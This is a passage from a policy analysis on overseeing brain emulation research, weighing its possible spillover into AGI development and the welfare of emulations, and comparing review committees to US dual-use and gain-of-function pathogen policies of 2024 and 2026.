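No leading AI system is publicly known to have used a method taken from a connectome in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence because companies publish little about their methods, but it fits the longer record. Critics accept that little has passed from neuroscience to AI, but they attribute this to neuroscience's limited progress so far. If they are right, the past is a poor guide to what would follow a real advance. At least one company, Flourish, is betting on such an advance. It has reportedly raised $500 million, and one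 of its neuroscientists has described collecting data at several scales to help find the brain's "core algorithm".

The memo's guess, based on the historical record, is that neuroscience will contribute about 3 per cent of future AI progress on average, though the most likely figure is zero. An extra $100 million for emulation would be about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.2 per cent of a year, so the money would bring AGI forward by a little under a day.

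Every input is rough, and the author acknowledges relying heavily on the AI model Claude for the calculations. The spending figure is one weak point, since *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year, which would raise the answer to about two days. The memo also considers a 20 per cent chance per decade of a sudden insight that speeds up AI by five years. That raises neuroscience's contribution to 10 per cent and the effect of the $100 million to between two and three days. If a dollar spent on emulation were ten times as likely as the average dollar to produce the insight, the figure would still be under a month. These are averages, and the money would nearly always have no effect but would very occasionally save AI developers years.

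### The benefit on the other side

The memo mainly considers whether emulation could make the arrival of AGI safer, and its conclusion is discouraging. It forecasts AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and human emulation at least a year or so after that. Emulating one person in real time might take about 20,000 top-end AI chips and cost $40,000 an hour, so AI would do almost any job more cheaply.

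The author therefore sees a use for emulations only if AGI is close or already here, the world has agreed to halt its further development, and copies of trusted people offer something that living people with AI assistance cannot. The author gives that combination a 1 per cent chance and assumes that, if it occurred, having emulations before the halt collapsed would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) by ten percentage points. Spending $100 million now would make emulations available about a third of a month sooner, which adds about 0.3 percentage points to the chance that they arrive in time. Together these figures imply that the money would lower existential risk by about three in a million. The author concludes that $10 million might be worth spending and that $1 billion looks like poor value.

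Bringing AGI forward by a day matters when the benefit is this small, though the memo treats it as negligible. If an extra year before AGI would reduce existential risk by 0.14 percentage points, bringing AGI forward by 0.8 days would cancel the whole benefit of the $100 million. Anyone who thinks AGI is seriously dangerous would probably value an extra year more highly than that. If the memo's numbers are roughly right, the spending could therefore do net harm, though the harm from any one project of this size would usually be tiny.

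### When spillover would still matter

AI is already advancing quickly with almost no help from emulation. If current methods lead to AGI within a few years, a learning rule extracted from a mouse brain in 2040 will come too late to affect when AGI arrives. The field is also so small that everyone who works specifically on emulation could fit in one workshop room, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*. Ordinary neuroscientists or a company like Flourish might make the important discovery first.

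Spillover would matter more if current methods stopped improving before AGI. Byrnes expected in 2023 that language models would level off before they could transform the world. In the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), he also discussed why brain-inspired approaches may be the most plausible route to AGI. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, which makes his earlier prediction harder to defend, but nobody knows whether they will keep improving until they reach AGI. If they do not, developers will look for whatever is missing, and the brain is the only working example of general intelligence they can study.

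Governments might also restrict the large training runs behind the leading AI systems. Someone could still test a learning rule from the brain with a small network on an ordinary computer, and the work would look like neuroscience. Emulation research could then weaken the restrictions by providing another route to AGI. This complicates the best case for emulation, because in the memo, emulations are useful only when the world has halted AGI development, which is also when spillover would do the most damage.

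### What each stage could pass on

Brain mapping produces data and scanning methods. Safety researchers like Byrnes would probably be the first to benefit from maps of the hypothalamus. Maps of the cortex would interest AI developers more, though a map alone would add little to the research they can already read. Maps combined with recordings of the same neurons, such as the MICrONS data from mouse visual cortex, are more informative because they show what the circuits do. Better scanning methods would help everyone, including companies looking for the cortex's algorithm.

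Spillover is most likely to come from modelling, because researchers would have to discover learning rules. Most existing emulations don't need these rules because they keep the long-term strengths of their connections fixed. To find the rules, the memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and then destroying each one to read its molecular state. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Academic groups and start-ups hoping to replace current AI methods could test the resulting rules cheaply, and large AI companies could scale up whatever worked.

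A running emulation would let researchers remove one feature at a time and see what stopped working, which is far harder in a living animal. AI developers would learn which features they could ignore. They could also use distillation, training an ordinary neural network to imitate the emulation's behaviour. The memo's author guesses that it would be fairly easy to imitate the next few seconds of behaviour and much harder to imitate the way thoughts and beliefs develop over months. There would be little commercial demand for a distilled mouse, but a public demonstration that it worked would encourage companies to try larger brains.

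Faster brain simulation would do little for most AI companies. AI chips get much of their speed from circuits that multiply large, dense tables of numbers, and brain simulations cannot use those circuits because so few neurons fire at any moment. Methods that update a connection only when a signal arrives would mainly interest designers of brain-like chips. A bigger concern is that a company with large data centres could take a published model of a mouse cortex, enlarge it a thousandfold and train it on its own data. Without the brain's learning rules, though, the company would have to use ordinary training methods, and the model might work no better than its existing networks.

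## Deciding which projects need review

Most brain emulation research needs no special review. A laboratory that scans a slice of mouse brain or corrects mistakes in a worm's wiring diagram is unlikely to make anything suffer or to help an AI company much. A committee that examined every such project would have little time for the few that need review. Most pathogen research is also harmless, so the American policies use short definitions that investigators can check their plans against.

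### The three conditions of the 2024 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) set three conditions for each of its categories, and a project had to meet all three to fall into that category. For Category 1, the work had to involve a listed agent or toxin, it had to produce, or be reasonably likely to produce, one of nine listed outcomes, and the institution or the funder had to judge it to be dual use research of concern (DURC).

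OSTP took most of the agent list from existing lists. The list included the government's "select agents", which laboratories may hold only under federal regulation, and most of the pathogens in NIH's two highest risk groups. The nine outcomes included making a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, infect new hosts, escape detection or resist treatment.

Category 2 covered any pathogen with pandemic potential, meaning one likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill, and any other pathogen that the work was likely to turn into one. It had no list of named agents. Its four outcomes were greater transmissibility in humans, greater virulence in humans, better evasion of human immunity, and the making, use or transfer of an eradicated pathogen or a known PEPP. Reviewers then judged whether the result might seriously threaten public health, the health system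 or national security.

A project that met both definitions counted as Category 2. The U.S. government's companion *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) advised investigators to check for Category 2 first. The committee still had to look for DURC risks in a Category 2 project, because a pathogen can escape and the paper describing it can also help someone make another.

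An investigator could usually use a checklist to determine whether an agent was covered. Deciding whether an outcome was likely required predicting what the experiment would produce. The final judgement, which the policy left to the institution's committee and the funder, depended on conditions outside the laboratory, such as how many people were already immune.

| | Category 1 (2024) | Category 2 (2024) | DGOF and potential DGOF (2026) |
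|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Listed agents and toxins | Any pathogen with pandemic potential, or likely to gain it | Any harmful biological agent or toxin |
| Outcomes | Nine | Four | Seven |
| Judgement | Could someone misapply the results to do serious harm? | Could the pathogen seriously threaten the public? | Could the research have significant negative societal consequences? |
| Result | Review by the funding agency | Review by the parent department as well | No federal money for DGOF; outside review for potential DGOF |

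### Judgement in place of an agent list

The U.S. Government's 2026 policy keeps a list of outcomes but drops the list of agents. Work with a biological agent is DGOF research if it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could have "significant negative societal consequences". It is potential DGOF research if it "could potentially result" in one of the same outcomes, with the same possible consequences. Six of the outcomes regroup the nine from Category 1. The seventh, bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent, comes from Category 2.

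Almost any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing now counts as a biological agent, so this condition excludes very little research on disease. For example, the 2024 list left out the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, so a project likely to make the disease harder to treat fell outside Category 1. Under the 2026 policy, the same project would need review, or would lose its federal funding, if the consequences could be serious enough.

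Most of the filtering therefore depends on the phrase about societal consequences. The phrase is defined, almost circularly, as an event with substantially negative effects on an area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The examples are more useful, and include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The definition also allows for information hazards, so the phrase covers both the main concern of Category 1, the misuse of results, and that of Category 2, the release of a pathogen.

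### How likely an outcome has to be

Nobody can know the result of an experiment in advance, so any such definition needs a threshold of likelihood. For years, American policy used "reasonably anticipated" without explaining it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised this in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). The health department's 2017 rules required funding agencies to refer projects that were "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but gave no standard for deciding which projects met that threshold.

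One expert told the auditors that some readers might take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". On either reading, a project with a one-in-five chance of producing an enhanced pathogen would have escaped review. Health department officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, but the NIH institute that funds most of this work had instructed its staff, in its own written guidance, to err on the side of inclusion.

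Under OSTP's 2024 guidance, an outcome is reasonably anticipated if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". It need not be the most likely outcome or have a 50 per cent chance, but the definition excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. In the guidance's example, an influenza experiment needs review because it could make the virus spread more easily, even though it will probably weaken it. Investigators must consider what other experts would think, but they need not consult them.

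Under the guidance, an experiment's hypothesis counts as an expectation about its result. An investigator cannot tell a funder that a change will probably make a virus more transmissible and then tell the safety committee that nobody expects this. The same rule would be useful for brain emulation, where researchers sometimes promote their work's benefits for AI. Researchers who promised new learning algorithms in a grant application would find it hard to deny that they expected spillover into AI.

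The 2026 policy replaces the term "reasonably anticipated" with "has the potential" but keeps almost the same definition. The new term helps determine which institutions need a committee and when an investigator must stop work. The definitions of DGOF and potential DGOF research instead rely on "substantial risk" and "could potentially result", neither of which the policy defines. If "could potentially" means the same as "has the potential", the old threshold still applies, but if it means anything conceivable, it could cover very remote possibilities.

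The vagueness also matters more than it did in 2024, when the threshold decided only whether a project needed review. Now "substantial risk" separates research the government will not fund from research it may fund. An investigator whose experiment has a one-in-five chance of a listed outcome cannot tell from the policy whether the government could fund it.

### What lists and judgement miss

A list cannot include undiscovered pathogens, and officials may have reasons to leave out known ones. The health department told GAO that adding a newly emerged virus such as SARS-CoV-2 to the select agent list would burden testing and treatment centres with reports and inspections during an outbreak. The law allows the department to suspend those duties for at most 60 days. OSTP accepted in 2024 that "no policy or set of guidelines can anticipate every possible situation" and encouraged institutions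 to look voluntarily for DURC involving unlisted agents. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes the 2026 policy's attention to grey areas because no number of lists can cover everything biology may produce.

When review depends on judgement rather than a list, two committees can assess the same experiment and disagree. MITRE (2023), a non-profit that advises the federal government, warned before the 2024 policy that moving away from agent lists and a "checklist" approach would make enforcement subjective and uneven. It also pointed out that some institutions rely on one person to oversee all their research, and that person cannot be an expert on everything. Investigators who want to avoid review can also interpret rules that depend on judgement in their own favour more easily than they can a list,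 because a laboratory either works with a listed agent or it does not.

The word "list" can mislead here, because both policies list outcomes and both require judgement. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), an article for a federation of biology societies, describes the change much as OSTP does, as a move away from a list of pathogens. That is true of Category 1, but Category 2 already had no such list, so the 2026 policy extends to all agents a method that OSTP had previously reserved for the most dangerous ones. Reviewers will probably still consider the agent. A more recent GAO report found that the health department's procedures generally involve assessing both the pathogen and the proposed experiment.

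Defined criteria should make committees' decisions more consistent and easier to audit. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a working paper published on 2 September 2026, recommends that federal agencies adopt an objective and transparent framework with defined criteria for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which could help both expert reviewers and AI systems. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly concludes that oversight would benefit from clear and specific definitions of the outcomes that cause concern. Defined criteria cannot settle how much harm is "significant", which is partly a question of values, and investigators could learn to write proposals that fall just outside them.

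Labels are a poor substitute for either method. Signature Science's *Discerning Dangerous Gain of Function* describes a review of nearly 20,100 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned "gain of function", of which 145 appeared to be dangerous. A blog post about the review, *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), puts the number that meet the federal criteria at only 15. The two counts may reflect different criteria, but both are under 1 per cent of the papers reviewed. The post adds that most dangerous research does not carry the label. Labels are unreliable in emulation too. Eon Systems called its virtual fly an upload, while a group that built a far more complete model might call it only a simulation.

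### An illustrative test for emulation

The draft test below is only an illustration. It keeps the three conditions of the 2024 policy but replaces the agent with the organism being emulated and the completeness of the emulation. It also treats welfare risks and spillover risks separately, because a project can carry a high risk of one kind and almost none of the other.

| | Welfare | Spillover |
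|---|---|---|
| Organism | Animals on a list of those that may be sentient, such as insects, fish and mammals | Any animal |
| Completeness | The model includes most of the brain, or the circuits that register harm | The model or data show how connections change with experience, or how the brain performs a general ability |
| Outcomes | Activity that would accompany pain, fear or deprivation in the living animal; long total running time, counting copies and speed | A learning rule that works outside the model; an ordinary neural network that has acquired an ability from the emulation; transfer of either to an AI developer |
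| Judgement | Could the harm be serious if the model can feel? | Could a developer use the result, with little further work, to make general AI systems much more capable? |

The list of animals could follow Birch's candidates for sentience. A rule for how complete a model must be is harder to write, because every brain model leaves something out, whereas a laboratory either has a virus or does not. A percentage of neurons would be easy to check but would often mislead. In mice, the cerebellum mainly coordinates movement but contains more than half of the brain's neurons, so a model of it alone would count as most of a mouse brain, although it probably could not suffer. A much smaller model that included the pain pathways might be a greater concern. Naming the circuits is more accurate but requires reviewers who know the anatomy.

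The outcomes for welfare describe what happens in the model and avoid the word "suffering". Pathogen outcomes work because researchers can measure them, and experts broadly agree on how to tell whether a virus spreads more easily. There is no such agreement on whether any simulation can suffer, so functionalists and followers of Searle would apply a rule about the "non-trivial likelihood" of suffering differently. Both groups could still agree that an experiment would activate a model's pain pathways. The final judgement is then only about how bad the harm would be if the model could feel. This is more cautious than pathogen policy, because it triggers review even when the harm may be impossible.

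For spillover, the threshold may instead be too high. A single project has only a tiny chance of producing an insight that speeds up AI by years, an outcome most experts would call technically possible but highly unlikely. The 2024 threshold would therefore exempt almost every project, even though nearly all the expected harm comes from the rare one that produces such an insight.

The 2026 policy offers a partial solution, because it also covers research that "seeks" a listed outcome. A project that set out to find the cortex's learning rule would need review even if it would probably fail. This is also easier to check, since a proposal states the project's goals. But this test would miss a researcher who found a learning rule by accident while trying to make a simulation more stable. The 2024 policy covered accidental findings by including research that "does result" in a listed outcome,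 and a rule for emulation could do the same.

### A worm, a fly and a mouse cortex

A worm model, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues, is the easiest case. The worm is not among Birch's candidates, so the project would not need a welfare review, however complete the model became. It would need a spillover review only if the researchers were studying how the worm's connections change as it learns. Like any list, this one can become outdated, and if the evidence about worms changed, worm projects would go unreviewed until someone updated the list.

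The whole-brain fly model by Shiu and colleagues is a less clear case. Insects are on the list, and the model includes most of the brain, so it meets the conditions for organism and completeness. The published experiment on feeding would still not need review, because it stimulated only taste neurons, and between stimuli the model does nothing that could resemble fear or hunger. An experiment that activated the neurons that detect injury would need review, though the committee might reasonably approve short runs with few conditions, given that the model has no hormones or learning. The test applies to the experiment as well as the model, just as work with a dangerous virus does not always involve trying to enhance it.

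The draft also burdens ordinary scientists. Anyone who simulated a whole fly brain and wanted to study its response to injury would have to notify a committee, although most neuroscientists would probably consider the chance of feeling remote. A stricter condition for review, such as covering only models that include learning and hormones, would remove that burden. But it would also encourage researchers to leave out one feature to avoid review, and nobody knows which features matter for feeling.

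In the last case, which is hypothetical, a university builds a successor to the Allen Institute's simulated mouse cortex and licenses it to an AI company. Mice are on the list, but the existing simulation has only about an eighth of a mouse brain's neurons and none of the deeper regions. If the cortex produces experience by itself, the model might include everything that matters. Some neuroscientists give the brainstem a larger role and would consider the model badly incomplete. A committee could settle the other two cases largely by checking facts, but here it would have to take a side on whether the model is complete or treat the doubt as a reason for review.

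Spillover depends on what the university licenses to the company. The company would learn little from a model with fixed connections that it could not read in published papers. If the university had also worked out how the connections change with experience, the licence would give the company a possible training method and a model to test it on. The draft lists transfer to a developer, so it would then require review of the licence.

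That item follows the 2024 policy, which counted the transfer of a known PEPP as a Category 2 action even if nobody planned to alter it. None of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy mentions transfer. A test for emulation that copied the 2026 list would cover the search for a learning rule but miss the sale of one the university already had. The company's later work would raise a separate problem, since federal research policy has little control over privately funded work.

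### Whether the two harms are dual-use harms

The DURC definition is hard to apply to spillover because it requires that someone could misapply the results, and could do so with "no, or only minor, modification". An AI company that uses a rule from the mouse brain to train a better system is not obviously misapplying anything, since many neuroscientists would be pleased to see their work used this way. The danger comes from the combined effect of many such advances, and perhaps no single company intends harm.

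The requirement that research be open to misuse with no more than minor modification excludes most of the remaining projects. The 2024 guidance treats the risk of misuse as higher when someone can use the research directly than when misuse requires significant further scientific advances. It also directs committees to consider how soon misuse could happen, how much skill it would take, and whether other necessary knowledge is readily available. A connectome is low-risk on nearly all these points, because turning it into a better AI system would require discoveries that nobody has made. A learning rule measured in living cells is a borderline case, because developers might need years to make it work at scale. Only a finished product, such as working training code or a network distilled from an emulation, clearly needs no more than minor modification.

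The guidance on skill and cost would mislead a committee reviewing spillover. Under that guidance, research counts as safer when misuse would require expensive equipment or great technical skill, which makes sense if the likely culprit is a terrorist with limited means. But the developers most likely to use a finding from emulation research have billions of dollars and some of the world's best programmers, so neither requirement would slow them down much. A committee would have to judge how easily those companies could use a result, so it would need members who know how the companies work.

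Dropping the phrase for spillover would subject the early maps and measurements to review. But almost any good neuroscience could eventually help someone build AI, and so could much of mathematics and computer science. Without some limit on the distance between a result and its use, the definition would cover whole disciplines, for a harm that is probably small on average. Keeping the phrase would limit spillover review to a handful of late-stage projects, and reviewers could do little about the earlier work that made those projects possible. That is a real gap, but a committee asked to trace every possible path from a brain scan to AGI would mostly be guessing.

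The 2026 definition would suit spillover better in some ways. It does not require misuse or set a limit on modification, and it counts damage to the economy or national security, both of which a sudden advance in AI could plausibly cause. But emulation still falls outside the policy, which also exempts most purely computational research.

Welfare harm does not fit the DURC definition, because it can occur without anyone misusing the results. An emulated mouse could suffer in a painkiller test that has a good purpose and goes exactly as planned. Locking up the data or delaying the paper would not help the mouse. The harm also falls on the research subject, which the definition does not protect.

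Category 2 is a closer model because it covers research that creates something dangerous, even if nobody misuses it. But enhanced pathogens are reviewed to keep them from escaping, and an emulation can suffer even in a secure laboratory. The nearest precedent for this kind of harm is the review of animal experiments, where a committee considers what will happen to the animal during the study.

Misuse becomes relevant once researchers share a working emulation. Someone who downloaded a sentient mouse emulation could torment it, or run thousands of copies in conditions that no university would allow, without modifying the file. This matches the DURC phrase more exactly than any form of spillover does. The existing definition would still not cover it, because the only victims would be emulations.

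## The investigator's declaration and the institution's committee

Under US pathogen policy, the principal investigator is the first to check whether a project meets the definition of risky research. Investigators know their planned work better than anyone else, but they also have the most to lose if it needs review. The institution's committee, the IRE, is meant to correct their mistakes and work out the safeguards.

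### What the investigator declares

Under the U.S. government's 2024 policy, investigators had the fairly narrow task of checking a project's agent and likely outcomes against the policy's criteria. They left the judgement about harm to the institutional review entity (IRE). Investigators who found a match reported it in the grant proposal. The funding agency reviewed the science first and notified the institution if it was considering funding the project. The IRE confirmed or corrected the investigator's assessment only after this notice. If the project fell into either of the policy's two categories, the IRE weighed the risks and benefits and drafted a risk mitigation plan.

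The U.S. Government's 2026 policy leaves the whole question to the investigator, who must also decide whether a project could have "significant negative societal consequences". Investigators have to consider biological, physical, technological, informational and "epistemic" risks, but the policy does not explain what "epistemic" risks are. The written attestation is required even when the answer is "no". When the answer is yes or maybe, the IRE starts work before the agency has seen the proposal, so committees will analyse some projects that are never funded.

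The attestation matters most for projects that the investigator considers harmless. Under the 2024 policy, the IRE normally took up a project only after the investigator flagged it, so an honest mistake could go unnoticed unless the agency asked questions. The 2026 policy requires the institution to attest that it has evaluated every proposal and that the investigator's answer is correct. A contact officer also certifies that each application is truthful, and a false attestation can cost the institution its federal funding.

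The policy does not explain how an institution should check the majority of projects, which are harmless. Colorado State University's *Institutional Review Entity (IRE)* page tells staff that all life science research at the university will need review for its potential to be DGOF. This is thorough but requires a great deal of reviewing. Even under the 2024 policy, which covered fewer agents, COGR told institutions to expect a substantial increase in the number of projects needing at least an initial review.

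### How often anyone reports a concern

There is little direct evidence on how well investigators spot risks in their own work, but some journals and funders have published counts of what they flagged. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) lists several of these counts. The journals of the American Society for Microbiology sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. Nature's publisher identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions as having dual-use potential and rejected none for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, flagged two grant applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both down because the science was weak.

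Dangerous research may simply be rare. Signature Science's later review of gain-of-function papers, in which fewer than 1 per cent looked dangerous, fits that explanation. Rappert suspects that the low numbers also reflect how reviewers look for risk and weigh it against benefits. He cites many scientific bodies that thought researchers needed more education about the harmful uses of their work. If they were right, many investigators would answer "no" in good faith because they had never considered those uses.

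A dispute at Boston University in 2022 shows how an investigator and a funder can disagree about what needs declaring. That October, researchers there posted a paper on a modified coronavirus. An official at the NIH institute that had supported the laboratory said the team's grant applications and progress reports had not made clear that it would do this work. The university replied that its biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the experiments, that university money had paid for them, and that they had not made the virus more dangerous.

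This could happen without anyone lying, because the rules depended on what researchers expected an experiment to produce, and a team that expected nothing dangerous had nothing to declare. The biosafety committee's approval did not answer the funder's question of whether the work needed federal review, because such a committee mainly judges whether a laboratory can do the work safely. A written attestation would have recorded the team's reasoning, but the team might well have given the same answer.

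### The committee's rules

In *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*, Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee that most institutions had given the IRE's job to their existing biosafety committee. She thought that limiting the original DURC policy to fifteen agents encouraged "checkbox compliance", because anyone working with other agents could ignore it. She also believed that having to evaluate their projects made researchers stop and think about the risks, but she offered no measurements.

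The 2026 policy keeps the committee but leaves out much of the procedure.

| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At least five members | At least five members |
| Expertise | Broad enough for the institution's research, including biosafety and containment | Life sciences, with enough knowledge to review potential DGOF research |
| Conflicts of interest | Members step aside from projects they work on or have a direct financial interest in | Members must have no conflicts with research they review |
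| Form | A new committee, an existing one or an outside one | Not specified |
| Deadlines | 30 days after its review to notify the agency; 90 days after placing a project in a category to send the mitigation plan | None for the institution |
| Appeal | Investigators can appeal inside the institution | None mentioned |
| Openness | Review procedures must be public | None required |

Investigators could appeal a finding that their project fell into Category 1 or Category 2, but a colleague who thought the committee had wrongly cleared a project could not appeal. The funding agency could still overrule the committee. Institutions may keep an appeal route under the 2026 policy, and agencies may restore some of the missing procedure in their guidance. UCLA has published interim procedures for its IRE and warns that they may change when that guidance appears.

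Losing the outside option could matter a good deal to small institutions. One passage of the 2026 policy requires an IRE only where federally funded research has the potential to be DGOF, while another requires one at every institution that receives any federal money for the life sciences. If the second passage governs, a college with a single federal biology grant must find five qualified reviewers. The policy neither forbids nor explicitly allows sharing a committee with a neighbouring institution.

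In 2024, the mitigation plan described how researchers would carry out and communicate risky work safely. The 2026 plan must instead ensure that no DGOF research takes place, and its definition adds that it is "not a plan on how to allow" DGOF or potential DGOF research. This is confusing, because potential DGOF research needs a plan and may go ahead with one.

### What biosafety staff expected to go wrong

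Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, report on a workshop they held in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024, seven months before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The 45 participants included biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The organisers invited them through professional networks and associations, aiming for a mix of jobs and institutions, and promised them anonymity. Participants met twice as a whole group and held 16 discussions in small, randomly drawn groups. The team searched more than 200,000 words of transcript for recurring themes.

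Most participants supported the policy's aims, but many could not tell what it covered. They objected to undefined words such as "likely" and "highly". They did not know what a mitigation plan had to contain or who would judge it. One asked whether mitigation meant dropping the research, switching to another organism or restricting publication. Another described a university that had stopped preparing while it waited for guidance from the funding agencies.

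Another complaint was that the policy gave institutions new duties but no funds to carry them out. One participant wondered whether staff would have to go back through 200 existing projects. Another predicted that investigators would become "wordsmiths" who learned to describe their work in ways that avoided review.

The workshop is good evidence of what worried people in these jobs, but weaker evidence of how the policy would have worked. Participants came by invitation, and they would have had to do the extra work. The paper does not report how many of them held each view. Nobody had yet applied the policy, so the remark about wordsmiths was a prediction.

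Some complaints also do not match the policy. One participant asked how the government was defining "directly" and "reasonably", but "directly" came from the earlier definition, and the 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated". Another worried about reviewing all the university's routine *E. coli* work, although ordinary laboratory strains were not on the agent list. These mistakes make the participants less reliable critics of the policy, but they support the paper's main finding, because if specialists who apply such rules for a living mix up the old and new versions, ordinary investigators will too.

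### Different committees, different answers

Clearer wording would not make every committee reach the same decision. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced DURC reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four real projects from a student competition, using questions adapted from the government's guide for institutions. Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project. For some projects, their ratings covered four of the five points on the risk scale, and they also disagreed about which precautions to recommend.

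The experts differed just as widely about the field as a whole, with estimates of the share of synthetic biology research that could be DURC ranging from 3 to 100 per cent. The students' average estimate was almost the same as the experts', but the students disagreed with each other less, so experience evidently did not make the reviewers agree more.

Greene and colleagues studied individual experts, whereas an IRE discusses a project before deciding. Discussion can bring one committee to a shared view, but a committee at another university may reach a different one. The sample was small, and none of the projects involved a listed agent, so no rule required a committee to review them. The experts therefore had to rely on judgement more than they would in a typical Category 1 case. An emulation committee would be in a similar position, and its members might also disagree about whether the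 harm was even possible.

### What an emulation researcher could honestly declare

If investigators had to declare whether their emulation could suffer, functionalists and followers of Searle would answer differently. A penalty for false statements would not help, because both answers would be sincere. Whether a project reached the committee would then depend on the investigator's philosophy of mind.

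The 2024 division of labour suits emulation better than the 2026 one. Investigators could report facts, and the committee could judge what followed from them. Using the draft test in the previous section, a form could ask:

- which animal the researchers are copying and which parts of its brain the model includes
- whether any experiment will activate circuits that register injury, hunger or fear
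- how many copies will run, for how long and at what speed
- whether the project will measure or model how connections change with experience
- who will receive the model, the data and any learning rules

A researcher who thought the exercise pointless could still answer these questions accurately. Some answers would be forecasts, since nobody knows exactly what a new model will do, but the researcher could check them against the program's activity once it runs.

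Checking would also be easier than in pathogen research. An emulation is a file, so a reviewer with the right skills could open it to see which brain regions it contains and check the computer's logs to see how long it had run. This would expose some misleading descriptions. For example, a researcher might describe a nearly complete fly brain as a set of separate circuit models running on the same computer, but a reviewer could see from the file that the circuits were connected. The committee could not check projects it did not know about.

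Spillover is harder to declare, because a neuroscientist may not know what an AI company would find useful. Questions about learning rules and recipients would catch the obvious cases. To catch the rest, the committee would need a member who knew enough about machine learning to recognise a valuable result that the investigator thought was a technical detail.

Many emulations will also combine parts that different people made, as Eon Systems' virtual fly did. The scientists who mapped the fly's brain could not have declared an experiment that someone else would think of later. A declaration at the start of each mapping project would therefore miss many of the cases that matter for welfare. Whoever proposes to run the combined system would have to make a new declaration.

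### Who would sit on an emulation committee

A committee reviewing emulation would need at least five kinds of expertise. A neuroscientist could say which circuits a model contained and what was missing. A consciousness scientist would know which theories of consciousness treated the missing parts as essential. Someone with experience of animal welfare, such as a laboratory vet, could recognise activity that would indicate pain or deprivation in the living animal. A machine learning researcher would judge spillover. A security specialist would consider who could steal or copy the model.

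The rules for IREs would not produce such a committee. The 2026 policy requires five members with expertise in the life sciences, so five virologists would meet the requirement. Even with one member from each of the five fields, a single recusal would leave the committee without anyone who understood part of the project. Eight or nine members would be safer. Consciousness science in particular needs more than one seat, because the existing views of a lone functionalist or follower of Searle could decide every difficult case.

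In a 2019 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, the philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel suggested protecting AI systems by having oversight committees examine research that might create beings with morally important experiences. They modeled these on the committees that review animal experiments and stem-cell research. The members would include AI designers, consciousness scientists, ethicists and interested members of the public. Basl and Schwitzgebel expected such committees to approve all the AI research being done at the time.

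The independent panel in Birch's licensing scheme could have more power than an advisory committee, because a researcher could lose the licence to continue. Birch's proposal and Basl and Schwitzgebel's were both designed to address harm to the artificial system itself, not spillover. A committee covering both risks would need security and industry knowledge that Basl and Schwitzgebel had no reason to include in theirs.

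Public members of a committee reviewing brain emulation would have a different role from those on a pathogen committee. The 2026 policy encourages IREs to include local people, who could be infected if a virus escaped from a nearby laboratory. A simulated mouse poses no such risk to them. But the mouse cannot speak for itself, and the other committee members may benefit from the research, so an outsider could usefully be responsible for arguing the animal's case.

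A large research university could probably find most of these people. It would already have neuroscientists, computer scientists, security staff and a committee on animal experiments, though perhaps nobody who studied consciousness. Conflicts of interest would be a bigger obstacle. Few people work on emulation, and they often work together. Machine learning professors may advise or own shares in the companies that would gain from spillover. The 2024 rule would let an emulation researcher review a rival's project. The 2026 ban on conflicts could exclude that person, but the policy doesn't define a conflict.

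The institution also has an interest in the decision, because it receives the grant and employs most of the reviewers. Recusing individual members does not remove that interest. Pathogen committees have the same problem, but they can at least compare their decisions with years of established practice. An emulation committee at a single university might see one difficult case in a decade, so its members would have little chance to learn from experience.

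For these reasons, a shared outside committee, which the 2024 policy allowed, would be the better choice for emulation. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) recommends something similar for the life sciences, with quick local review for low-risk projects and a national advisory panel for complex ones. Under this arrangement, a university's animal committee could review a fly model by checking the facts on the form, and would send a case like the mouse cortex, where reviewers have to take a position on consciousness, to the shared committee. The same few people would then judge all the hard cases, which would reduce the inconsistency that Greene and colleagues found among reviewers.

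A shared panel would pool expertise, but its mistakes would affect every institution. If its members agreed with Searle that simulating a brain does not produce a mind, no emulation in the country would receive protection, whereas separate committees would probably disagree and some would be cautious. The panel would also have to recruit from the same small field. It could look abroad or choose neuroscientists who have never worked on emulation, though they would rely more on what the investigator told them.

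## Passing high-risk projects up to the funder and beyond

An institution's committee does not make the final decision on the riskiest pathogen projects. The federal reviewers above it have more expertise and are further removed from the laboratory, but they depend on others to tell them which projects need their attention.

### Agency and department review in 2024

The U.S. government's 2024 policy left Category 1 decisions to the funding agency. The agency had to convene reviewers with expertise in science, biosafety, national security and ethics, and give law enforcement and intelligence agencies a chance to share relevant information. An official at or above the Senior Executive Service level, the government's senior management grade, had the final decision.

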